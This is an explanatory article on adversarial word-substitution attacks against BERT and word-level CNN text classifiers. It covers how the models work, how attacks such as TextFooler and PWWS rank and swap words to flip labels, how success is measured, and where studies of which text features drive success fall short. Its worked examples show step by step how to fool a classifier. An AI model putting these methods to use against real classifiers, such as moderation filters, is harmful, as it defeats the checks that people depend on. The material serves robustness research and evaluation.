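# Adversarial text attacks on BERT and word-level CNN classifiers: which features of a text make them succeed

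## BERT, the word-level CNN and what an attack on them is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" to a film review or "sport" to a news item. An adversarial attack alters a text slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong label while a human reader would still choose the right one. Word-substitution attacks do this by swapping a few words for near-synonyms. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a Python library of such attacks, a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack changed "perfect" to "spotless", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

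That swap might matter because of a text's content (which words it contains, how common they are, what sentiment they carry) or its structure (word order, syntax, style, length). Much of the evidence comes from attacks on two classifiers, BERT and an older, much simpler network called WordCNN. Both are dated, but researchers still use them as victim models, the usual term for the classifier under attack. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attacked WordCNN and BERT alongside the newer language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested BERT alongside LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. BERT and WordCNN combine words very differently, so a feature of the text that helps attacks on both is less likely to be a quirk of one design.

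### How WordCNN labels a sentence

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small sets of weights over its input and records how strongly they respond to each patch. The design came from image recognition. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) applied it to sentences with a single convolutional layer. Researchers studying attacks have trained close copies of that network ever since.

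The network first looks up each word in a table of word embeddings, which gives it a list of numbers, or vector, for that word. Kim's vectors have 300 numbers each and were learned beforehand from 100 billion words of Google News. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. In the original vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". After training on film reviews adjusted the vectors, it was "terrible".

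Next come the filters. A filter of width h is a set of weights w that the network multiplies with h neighbouring words at a time. If uᵢ stands for the vectors of the h words starting at position i, laid end to end, the filter's response at that position is

cᵢ = f(w · uᵢ + b)

where b is a constant and f a simple non-linear function. A sentence of n words gives n − h + 1 responses per filter. Max-pooling then keeps the largest response and discards the others:

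ĉ = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ₋ₕ₊₁)

Kim used 100 filters of each width, three, four and five words, so a sentence of any length is reduced to 300 numbers. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each label, and a softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

An invented example shows how much a word-level CNN's prediction depends on the pooling step. A toy network with two filters, each three words wide, classifies the six-word review "the film was slow but wonderful", which gives each filter four windows. One filter detects praise and feeds the positive label, and the other detects complaints and feeds the negative label, both with a weight of 1 in the final layer.

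| Window | Praise filter | Complaint filter |
|---|---|---|
| the film was | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| film was slow | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| was slow but | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| slow but wonderful | 4.0 | 1.1 |

After pooling, the praise filter contributes 4.0 and the complaint filter 2.5, and the softmax of those two values gives a positive probability of about 82%. Suppose we replace "wonderful" with "wondrous", whose vector matches the praise filter badly, so that the last window scores only 1.2 on it. On the complaint filter the window might rise to 1.3, still below 2.5. The positive probability falls to about 21% and the label flips, although only one of the six words has changed. Replacing "film" with "movie" would leave the output unchanged as long as the first two windows, the only ones that contain "film", stay below the maximum for each filter.

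In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained small word-level CNNs on reviews of films, electronics and local businesses, and traced each pooled value back to the n-gram (the run of n consecutive words) that produced it. By construction, an n-gram that no filter selects cannot affect the decision. But every filter has a maximum even on a text with nothing relevant in it, so some n-grams are selected by accident. To test whether all the selected n-grams matter, Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter and replaced every pooled value below it with zero. On film reviews this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly.

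Jacovi and colleagues also split each filter's score into one part per word. In the electronics model, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 (2.3 + 3.24 + 3.96). Replacing "extremely" with "not", which contributes −3.4, lowers the total to 2.86. Changing one word can therefore be enough for another phrase to score higher. A filter can also respond to more than one idea. One filter in the Yelp model responded strongly to both "was super intriguing" and "go wrong when", the latter because Yelp reviewers mostly write that you "can't go wrong".

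Jacovi and colleagues also found that the best-scoring phrases in real text scored on average 30% less than the best-scoring phrases that could be assembled from the vocabulary. This is because some words rarely or never appear in a given slot next to other high-scoring words, so training does not correct their scores there, which stay close to random. They remarked that inserting a few strange phrases could push a filter past its normal range and cause an error, but they did not test this.

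There is some disagreement about whether the largest response is also the most meaningful. *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) reports an experiment in which pooling took the nth-highest response instead of the highest. Performance varied with n in no regular pattern, which is a reason not to treat a high value as a sign of importance. Even so, only the responses that reach the final layer can affect the label.

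The CNN's design also limits how far word order can matter. Each slot of a filter has its own weights, so order matters within a window of three to five words, but the window's position doesn't. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the purpose of pooling as keeping the most important features wherever they occur in the sentence. With Kim's filter widths, no single filter can cover both a "not" and an adjective eight words later.

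### How BERT labels a sentence

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed BERT at Google. It is a transformer encoder, a stack of layers in which every position in the text exchanges information with every other position, rather than only with those in the same window.

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. BERT then adds a special marker to the front of the text. Each token gets a starting vector, which is the sum of embeddings for the token, its position, and the sentence it belongs to. The sentence embedding is useful only in tasks that compare two sentences.

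In each layer, self-attention computes, for every token, a set of weights over all the tokens to its left and right. The layer mixes those tokens' vectors in these proportions and, after some further processing, outputs the token's new vector. The base model has 12 such layers, with 12 separate sets of attention weights in each, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters. By the top layer, the vector for "slow" in the review above contains information from "but" and "wonderful", and the vector for the marker at the front contains information from the whole text. The classifier uses only the marker's vector.

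BERT is trained in two stages, and the first, pre-training, needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another in the source. The second stage, fine-tuning, is done separately for each task. It adds a single output layer on top of the marker's vector, with 768 weights per label (1,536 for a two-way sentiment task), and trains all the parameters further on labelled texts. Devlin and colleagues point out that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until this stage.

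For an attacker, the main difference from WordCNN is that changing any word in BERT's input alters every vector in the text at least a little, whereas changing "film" to "movie" left the toy network's output untouched. There may still be only a few words that matter a lot. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced the TextFooler attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, observed that only some key words strongly influence a prediction, and linked this to earlier evidence that BERT relies on statistical cues in particular words. Position embeddings give BERT access to word order across the whole text, but only experiments can show how much a fine-tuned BERT uses it.

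### What counts as an adversarial example

Jin and colleagues state two conditions. For a classifier F, an original text X and an altered text X′,

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the experimenter will accept. Experimenters usually compute Sim by turning each text into a vector with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

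Two more conditions matter just as much. The classifier must have labelled X correctly, which Guo and colleagues include in their problem statement. Otherwise an edit that moved a wrong label to the right one would count as an attack. The correct label of X′ must also be the same as that of X. Jin and colleagues require that human readers give both texts the same label, and that the altered text keep its meaning and read naturally, but their formula uses the similarity score Sim instead of human judgement. This is a weakness, because if an attack turns "a good film" into "a bad film" and the score stays above ε, the formula records a successful attack even though the classifier's new answer of "negative" is correct.

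An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for anyone to notice, but any change to a text is visible. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the TextAttack library's documentation, explains that text attacks instead keep the altered text similar to the original. Some change a few characters in ways that pass for typing errors, so the text looks similar, and others use synonyms or paraphrases to keep the meaning similar.

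Recent work often sets a stricter goal than finding a text that passes a threshold. Guo and colleagues look for the text with the highest combined score for similarity and fluency among all those that flip the label within a fixed number of trials.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues broke sixteen seemingly different published attacks into the same four parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), uses the same scheme.

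The goal function defines when an attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels. With four news topics they differ, and getting a sports story labeled "business" may be harder than getting it labeled as any topic other than sports.

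The transformation proposes edits. For word substitution, it produces a candidate set, the replacement words the attack may use for a given word. The candidates can come from a thesaurus, a language model that fills in a blank, or nearby word vectors. Ordinary word vectors are risky because they can place antonyms close together, as in Kim's network, where "good" was next to "bad". Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

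Constraints rule out unacceptable candidates. In an example from Roth and colleagues, a part-of-speech rule would let "ecstatic" become "elated" but not "ecstasy". Other rules set a minimum sentence similarity, limit the number of changed words or prevent changes to stop words, which are grammatical words like "the" and "at".

The attack must then search for a combination of replacements that works. If a review has ten replaceable words with 50 candidates each, there are 51¹⁰ possible versions (roughly 10¹⁷), counting the option of leaving each word unchanged, so no attack can try them all. Most attacks are greedy. They rank the words by importance, measured by how far the victim's score for the correct label falls without the word, and change them one at a time, starting with the most important. Others keep several partial solutions at each step, as beam search does, or evolve a population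 of altered texts over many generations.

Six of the sixteen attacks show how the parts combine. All six aim for any wrong label, and all leave stop words alone.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | Word-vector distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| PWWS | WordNet, a lexical database | None further | Greedy, by word importance |
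| BAE | BERT's guesses for a blank | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | Counter-fitted vectors | Share of words changed, fluency, word-vector distance | Genetic algorithm |
| PSO | HowNet, a knowledge base of word meanings | None further | Particle swarm |
| HotFlip (word version) | Swaps chosen by gradient | Word-vector similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |

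TextFooler and PWWS search in much the same way and differ mostly in their candidate words and checks. This matters for explaining why attacks succeed, because some features of successful examples will come from the attack's word list and may have little to do with the classifier.

### Gradients, scores and labels

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts them into gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and blind attacks.

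A gradient-based or white-box attack has access to the victim's weights. The gradient shows how the classifier's error would change with a small change in each input number, so one backward pass through the network can estimate the effect of every possible word swap. These estimates are inexact because they treat the network as nearly linear around the original text, and swapping a word is not a small change. All other attacks are black-box attacks. A score-based attack submits texts and receives a probability for each label, so it can measure a word's importance by deleting the word and seeing how far the probability of the correct label drops. TextFooler works this way. A blind attack has no access to the victim's weights or outputs.

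Decision-based attacks are harder because the attacker receives only the winning label. If deleting a word leaves the label unchanged, the attacker can't tell whether the word was irrelevant or nearly decisive. Guo and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to substitute random synonyms until the label flips, then move back towards the original wording while keeping the wrong label. Liang and colleagues start from the original text and look for a small set of words that is enough to keep the label unchanged. They test a set by masking other words at random and counting how often the label stays the same. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" alone was not quite enough to keep the label, but "great" and "character" together were. The toy WordCNN's decision similarly depended on one short phrase.

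Guo and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are the realistic case, since most commercial services do not return confidence scores. In research on BERT and WordCNN, experimenters train the victim models themselves, so they choose how much access the attack has. That choice affects the results, because an attack that uses scores can pick its words far more precisely than one that uses only labels.

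### The benchmarks

Researchers studying these attacks repeatedly use four public datasets. The text lengths and accuracies below come from Jin and colleagues, who trained both classifiers on each dataset. Their WordCNN used Kim's filter sizes, and their BERT was the 12-layer base model.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | WordCNN accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Film reviews, one sentence each, positive or negative | 20 | 79.9% | 85.8% |
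| AG News | News items in four topics | 43 | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | Business reviews, positive or negative | 152 | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 89.7% | 92.2% |

These are accuracies on unaltered test texts. BERT is more accurate than the CNN on every dataset, though by less than one point on Yelp. One replaced word is 5% of an average MR review and under 0.5% of an average IMDB review. A long review also gives an attack many more places to try, but more evidence that it may have to overcome. Yelp's labels come from star ratings, with one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, so the lukewarm three-star reviews are missing.

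### How researchers measure an attack

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of texts the victim originally labeled correctly whose label the attack flips. TextAttack's documentation gives an example with 200 film-review sentences. The example uses typing errors to attack a classifier other than BERT or WordCNN, but the calculations are the same. The classifier labeled 157 of the 200 sentences correctly before the attack, which flipped 128 of those labels and left 29 unchanged. The success rate is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%.

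When a paper reports only the two accuracies, the success rate follows from them, as long as both refer to the same texts:

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

In a hypothetical example, an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 16% and another's from 95% to 19%. Its success rate is 80% against both (64/80 and 76/95), so by this measure they are equally vulnerable. The second classifier has the higher after-attack accuracy only because it started higher.

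Definitions of the success rate vary. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines it as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples. Applying that definition to all 200 sentences in the run above, including the 43 that the classifier got wrong before the attack, would give 171/200, or 85.5%.

The perturbation rate measures how much of the text the attack changed. Liang and colleagues write it as

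Pert(X, X′) = (1/L) Σ 1(wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′)

where L is the number of words and the sum counts the positions where the word differs. In the 200-sentence run it averaged 15.5%, or about three words out of nineteen. That average covers successful attacks only. Texts that resisted drop out of it, so a low perturbation rate can go together with a high number of failures.

Sentence similarity is usually the encoder cosine described above, computed on the finished examples. The encoder is a neural network that makes errors, so a high score is weaker evidence that the meaning survived than a human judgement is. The last common measure is the query count, the number of times the attack runs the victim on a version of the text. An attack that ranks words by deleting them one at a time uses one query per word for the ranking alone, about 20 for an MR review and about 215 for an IMDB review. Liang and colleagues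 compared attacks under a limit of 100 queries, too few to rank every word of a typical IMDB review this way.

These numbers mean little without the constraints behind them. Roth and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by success rate when their constraints differ, since looser constraints make success easier. PWWS does not check sentence similarity and TextFooler does, so PWWS could have a higher success rate simply because it allows swaps that TextFooler would reject. Showing that BERT resists attacks better than WordCNN likewise requires running the same attack with the same constraints on the same texts.

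## Content features, structural features and what it means to drive an attack

Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a review changes which word appears, how common that word is, and how well it fits the words around it. If the swap misleads BERT, any of these changes might be the cause. Researchers usually start by sorting such properties into content and structure, but a fair number don't fit cleanly into either category.

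A content feature depends on which words a text contains, and a structural feature depends on how the text arranges them. Shuffling the words roughly separates the two. "The film was slow but wonderful" and "but slow the was wonderful film" contain the same words with the same sentiment and frequencies, so word sentiment and frequency are content features. Shuffling destroys the syntax, so syntax is structural. Length survives shuffling but still counts as structural, because it doesn't depend on which words the text contains.

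### Hard cases

A word's part of speech depends on the sentence around it. "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, and Jin and colleagues list a resulting error in which TextFooler turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle". A count of the adjectives an attack replaced describes which words it targeted, so it makes sense to treat that count as content. The order of the parts of speech in a sentence is syntax.

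The frequency of a single word is a content feature, but the frequency of a word sequence depends on both content and structure. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence changes three trigrams (three-word sequences), while shuffling the sentence changes nearly all of them but keeps the same words. Evidence that attacks create rare trigrams therefore doesn't separate the effects of vocabulary and word order.

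Negation also involves both content (the presence of "not") and structure (what "not" applies to). "Funny, not dull" and "dull, not funny" contain the same three words but have opposite meanings. We can learn little about negation from word-substitution attacks, because they tend not to replace negation words. TextFooler, for example, never replaces stop words, and Jin and colleagues give "none" as an example of one.

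Punctuation mostly marks structure, as the comma does in "no, good film" compared with "no good film". But a classifier may also treat an exclamation mark as a token with its own vector. If reviewers use it more often in positive reviews, it can work much like a sentiment word.

A small change such as replacing "films" with "film" is probably the hardest case. The topic and sentiment stay the same, but WordCNN looks up a different vector, the new word has a different frequency, and the verb may no longer agree with it. TextFooler made a swap like this when it turned "their computer animated faces are very expressive" into "their computer animated face are very affective". Both "faces" and "face" are nouns, so the swap passed the part-of-speech check. This example alone doesn't show whether the odd adjective or the broken agreement did more to mislead the classifier. Morpheus, one of the sixteen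 attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, changes only inflections and so keeps the topic constant, but it targets translation systems.

*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), which is about detecting attacks, groups features differently. Its first class combines content and presentation as properties of the text, such as average word length. The second covers how natural each token is in its context, according to a language model, and the third covers the classifier's own activations and gradients. The third class is relevant because a feature of the text can only matter through what the classifier does with it.

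### Three meanings of "drive"

"Feature X drives attack success" can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Claim | Example | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks choose words with X | An attack mostly replaces sentiment words | Replaced words against all the words the attack could have replaced |
| The edit works by changing X | Swaps flip the label when the new word is rarer | Successful edits against failed ones, or edits that change X and little else |
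| Texts with X are easier to attack | Short reviews flip more often | The same attack on texts that differ in X |

In the "perfect" to "spotless" swap, the attack replaced the word that carries the sentiment with another strongly positive word, so the sentiment barely changed. If this happened regularly, attacks would be choosing sentiment words but not succeeding by changing sentiment. Something else about "spotless" would have to explain the error, perhaps that reviewers rarely use it about acting. Looking at the swapped words can't show whether sentences as short as this one are easier to attack.

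### The argument from content words

A common argument that attacks succeed through content goes roughly like this:

1. The words that successful attacks change are mostly content words, meaning nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
2. If successful attacks mostly change one kind of word, the classifier's errors come from that kind of word.
3. Changing a content word changes a text's content and leaves its structure alone.
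4. So attacks succeed through content.

The first premise is usually true, and the third is doubtful, as "face are" shows. The second is the main problem, because it holds only if the attack could have changed other kinds of words, and most attacks can't. None of the sixteen attacks in Morris and colleagues' library can replace stop words. TextFooler ranks every word by importance, then removes stop words from the ranking to protect the grammar. If "but" were the most important word for BERT's prediction on "slow but wonderful", TextFooler would rank it first and then skip it.

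Part-of-speech rules like those of TextFooler and HotFlip narrow the options further, and PSO only draws candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. BAE's recipe has a looser check that lets nouns and verbs replace each other. These attacks also swap one word for one word, so they can't reorder or shorten a sentence. Most of the words they change are content words, even if function words matter more to the classifier. This pattern comes from the rules of the attacks, so it is very little evidence about BERT or WordCNN.

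Removing an attack's rules about which words it can change isn't enough to show which features make it succeed. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, took 990 IMDB reviews, made 100 copies of each and deleted ten random words from every copy, whatever their part of speech. The deletions succeeded against a CNN over word embeddings, similar to WordCNN, on 12,873 of the 99,000 copies. Of these, 81.7% had lost at least one noun and 77.5% at least one verb, and they concluded that the classifier was most vulnerable to losing nouns and verbs.

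But ten random words will usually include a noun, whatever the classifier does. If nouns make up a share p of a review's words, the chance that ten random deletions include at least one noun is about

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 81.7% when p is about 16%, and for verbs a share of about 14% gives 77.5%. Those shares are ordinary for English prose, so the figures could look much the same if nouns and verbs had no special effect. For their main experiments, Samadi and Sullivan then allowed deletions of nouns, verbs and adjectives only, so those experiments could not have shown that anything else mattered.

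### What a study has to control for

Some edits flip a label by luck, so a study needs random edits for comparison. Jin and colleagues partly did this by keeping TextFooler's replacement step and the share of words it changed, but picking the words at random instead of by importance. BERT's accuracy on the MR film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On AG News it fell from 94.2% to 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. The random version therefore had a success rate of about 21% on MR and 14% on AG News, compared with 87% on both for the full attack. Choosing the right words clearly matters a lot, though this experiment doesn't show what those words have in common. The random version still looked for the most damaging synonym for each word, so completely random swaps would presumably do less damage.

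Failed edits are just as important. Samadi and Sullivan had 86,127 copies on which the deletions did not succeed, and the obvious next step was to count the nouns missing from those. If the share were also around 82%, losing a noun would not explain why deletions succeed. Pooling the successes is also a problem, since each review could contribute up to 100 of them and a few borderline reviews might supply much of the total. Comparing successful and failed edits of the same text avoids this. The same caution applies to *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which analyses successful examples by the share of words replaced and the changes in part of speech. These counts describe what the attack produces, but linking them to success would require the same counts for its failures.

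Base rates also matter for features other than parts of speech, because editors have habits. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how 30 linguistic features changed when people and language models rewrote truthful and deceptive statements. Language models raised the score for tone by 15.3 on average, while people lowered it by 0.95. Whether the original statement was truthful made no detectable difference to the change in tone. A rise in tone in machine-written attacks might therefore only reflect how language models write. To argue that it helps fool a classifier, one would have to compare how much tone rose in successful and failed rewrites.

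The constraints also have to stay fixed. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Searching for a Search Method* that new attacks often combine a new search algorithm with a new set of permitted edits, so either could explain a higher success rate. Claims about features have the same problem. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR dropped from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the edits changed too. In the review of the animated film, "expressive" became "diction" instead of "affective". Someone comparing the two sets of examples could easily conclude that BERT is sensitive to broken grammar, when only the similarity check had changed.

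None of these controls helps if the new label is correct for the altered text. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of the examples from four attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning, though a change of meaning doesn't always change the correct label.

### Lexical against syntactic features: an early comparison

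Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues (2019) made an early direct comparison of the two kinds of feature in *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power*, although they studied random damage to texts, not attacks. Their main interest was medical. They used 409 recordings of people describing a picture, 180 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease (DementiaBank), and 674 speech samples from people with and without aphasia, a language impairment (AphasiaBank). They added 500 IMDB reviews to see whether the results held for ordinary written language.

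Novikova and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and gave these, rather than the words themselves, to four simple classifiers: naive Bayes, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The appendix lists 37 lexical features, such as the number of different words, the ratio of different words to total words, and the entropy of word sequences (how varied and unpredictable they are). It also lists 22 syntactic features, such as the mean sentence length and the number of clauses per sentence.

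To damage the texts, Novikova and colleagues deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words at random. They measured a feature's vulnerability as

z = (value after deletion − mean in the original texts) / standard deviation in the original texts

and averaged z over all the features in each group. A value of 1 means that the features moved by as much as one standard deviation of the normal variation between texts. As printed, the formula would let a rise in one feature cancel a fall in another, but the published averages are all positive, so they may have used absolute values.

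| Words deleted | DementiaBank (lexical / syntactic) | AphasiaBank (lexical / syntactic) | IMDB (lexical / syntactic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| 60% | 1.21 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.85 / 1.31 | 0.93 / 0.51 | 1.61 / 0.31 |

Lexical features moved further on average, and the difference was statistically significant. AphasiaBank is a partial exception, since syntactic features moved further at 20% and the two moved equally at 40%.

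This happens because many of the lexical features count words or short word sequences, and deleting one word removes up to three trigrams and creates up to two new ones. Clauses are less affected by deletions. In one transcript, a sentence about a woman with a cloth in one hand and a plate in the other lost four words ("dish", "her", "and" and "is") and became "She's holding the cloth in right hand the plate she drying in her left". Novikova and colleagues count the same number of clauses and verb phrases in both versions.

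The second half of the study was about how much these changes matter for classification. For each dataset and classifier, Novikova and colleagues fitted

ΔF1 = α · z(syntactic) + β · z(lexical)

where ΔF1 is the change in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. They read the ratio α/β as the relative importance of syntax. It was above 1 everywhere: 1.80 to 1.98 on DementiaBank, 2.17 to 2.44 on AphasiaBank, and 3.74 to 7.15 on IMDB. They illustrate this with two transcripts by healthy speakers. In one, the trigram entropy fell by more than half after 20% of the words were gone, and the prediction became wrong only at 60%. In the other, the number of clauses per sentence rose by only 11% at the 20% level, and the prediction was already wrong. But every other feature of those transcripts was changing too, so the examples can't isolate the effect of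 either one.

Small shifts in sentence complexity may matter more, for instance because complexity varies little within each group of speakers. The regression itself may also explain the result. Its coefficients measure the change in F1 per unit of z, and both z values generally rise together as more words are deleted. With only four deletion levels to fit two coefficients, the regression can't easily separate the two effects, and the feature group that moves less needs a larger coefficient to account for the same loss. At 80% deletion, lexical features had moved 1.4 times as far as syntactic ones on DementiaBank, 1.8 times on AphasiaBank and 5.2 times on IMDB. The average importance ratios for the same datasets are 1.9, 2.3 and 5.6. Much of the syntactic advantage may therefore come from syntactic features moving less. Before any deletion, lexical features also took most of the top places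 when Novikova and colleagues ranked features by how clearly they differed between the classes, though the researchers caution that such a ranking doesn't guarantee predictive power.

The study is only loosely relevant to BERT and WordCNN. Several of its "lexical" features measure length or repetition, and none records whether a review contains "wonderful" or "terrible", so they are not content features in the sense used for attacks. BERT and WordCNN work directly from the words, so the comparison left out the information they probably use most. Novikova and colleagues also retrained and retested their classifiers at every deletion level, so the classifiers apparently learned from damaged text, whereas an attacker normally faces a classifier trained on clean text. They name substitutions, adversarial attacks and BERT as future work.

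Their method of relating changes in each feature to the change in classification would suit attacks well if researchers applied it text by text. But simply applying it to TextFooler would bring back the problem with the content-word argument. Swapping one noun for another leaves the number of words unchanged, and usually the number of clauses too, so most of the 22 syntactic features would hardly change, whatever BERT had learned about syntax.

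## How a word-substitution attack works, step by step

TextFooler, a greedy attack that uses the victim model's scores, is a good worked example because many other attacks follow the same steps with one or two changes.

### TextFooler on one short review

To measure the importance of a word wᵢ, TextFooler deletes it and runs the victim again. Let F_Y(X) be the victim's score for the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without the word. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance is the fall in the correct label's score:

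I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

If the deletion flips the label to a wrong label Ȳ, the importance also includes the rise in that label's score:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖wᵢ) − F_Ȳ(X)]

With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, the added term doubles the importance of any word whose deletion flips the label. This doesn't change the ranking, because deleting those words already lowers the correct label's score the most. With four news topics, the added term can change the ranking. Suppose a story scores 0.40 for sport, its correct label, and 0.35 for business. Deleting one word leaves sport at 0.36 and business at 0.39, which flips the label, so the word's importance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Deleting another word leaves sport at 0.34, still ahead of every other topic, so that word's importance is 0.06. TextFooler ranks the first word higher, although deleting it lowers the sport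 score by less.

To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose the victim model labels the review "a clumsy story rescued by a superb cast" positive with a score of 0.92. The review and all scores in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a (first) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| clumsy | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| story | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| rescued | 0.66 | 0.26 |
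| by | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| a (second) | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| superb | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| cast | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Only deleting "superb" flips the label, so its importance is (0.92 − 0.38) + (0.62 − 0.08) = 1.08. TextFooler then drops the stop words "a" and "by", leaving the order "superb", "rescued", "cast", "story", "clumsy". It never recalculates this order, even though each replacement may change how much the other words matter.

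Next, TextFooler collects candidate replacements for "superb". It takes the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, which were adjusted to pull synonyms together, and keeps those whose cosine similarity to "superb" is above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both numbers by experiment. A longer list or a lower cut-off would give the attack more options, but the replacements would be further from the original meaning.

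Two checks then shorten the list. A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word, according to an automatic tagger. TextFooler also puts the candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compute how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Candidates that score below the threshold ε drop out, and TextFooler runs the victim on the rest. With an ε of 0.80, the invented example continues like this:

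| Word | Candidate | Same part of speech? | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | yes | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| superb | magnificent | yes | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| superb | splendid | yes | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| superb | wondrous | yes | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| superb | grandiose | yes | 0.74 (rejected) | not run |
| superb | superbly | no (rejected) | not run | not run |
| rescued | saved | yes | 0.93 | 0.58 |
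| rescued | salvaged | yes | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| rescued | recovered | yes | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| rescued | rescuer | no (rejected) | not run | not run |

None of the candidates for "superb" flips the label, so TextFooler keeps the one with the lowest positive score, "wondrous", and moves on to "rescued". If no candidate had lowered the score, it would have left "superb" alone. It scores the candidates for "rescued" in the sentence that already contains "wondrous". Two of them flip the label, and TextFooler picks the one with the higher sentence similarity, "salvaged", even though "recovered" gives the wrong label a higher score.

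The attack stops at "a clumsy story salvaged by a wondrous cast", which the victim labels negative with a score of 0.55. It has changed two of the eight words, a perturbation rate of 25%. If TextFooler had reached the end of its word ranking without changing the label, the attack would have failed.

This example took 16 queries: one for the original text, eight for the deletions and seven for the candidates. Real attacks take many more because the candidate lists are longer. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries per review when attacking BERT on the MR film reviews, which average 20 words, so most of the queries test replacements.

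Jin and colleagues' paper describes the similarity check inconsistently. In the main text, the check compares the new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares the new sentence with the current, partly altered version. The two checks give the same result for the first replacement but can differ after that. If each of five replacements keeps the text 90% similar to the previous version, the final text may be much less than 90% similar to the original. An implementation that follows the pseudocode could therefore accept examples that the main text's check would reject.

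### Other ways to rank the words

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) replaces a word with an "unknown word" token instead of deleting it. The word's saliency is how much the correct label's score then falls. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same measure and represents the unknown word as a vector of zeros.

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) explains that PWWS tries all of a word's synonyms, finds the one that changes the victim's score most, and multiplies that change by the word's saliency. PWWS then replaces words in order of this product, starting with the highest. Suppose "superb" has a saliency of 0.50 but its best synonym lowers the score by only 0.02, while "rescued" has a saliency of 0.25 and a synonym that lowers the score by 0.30. The products are 0.01 and 0.075, so PWWS replaces "rescued"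 first.

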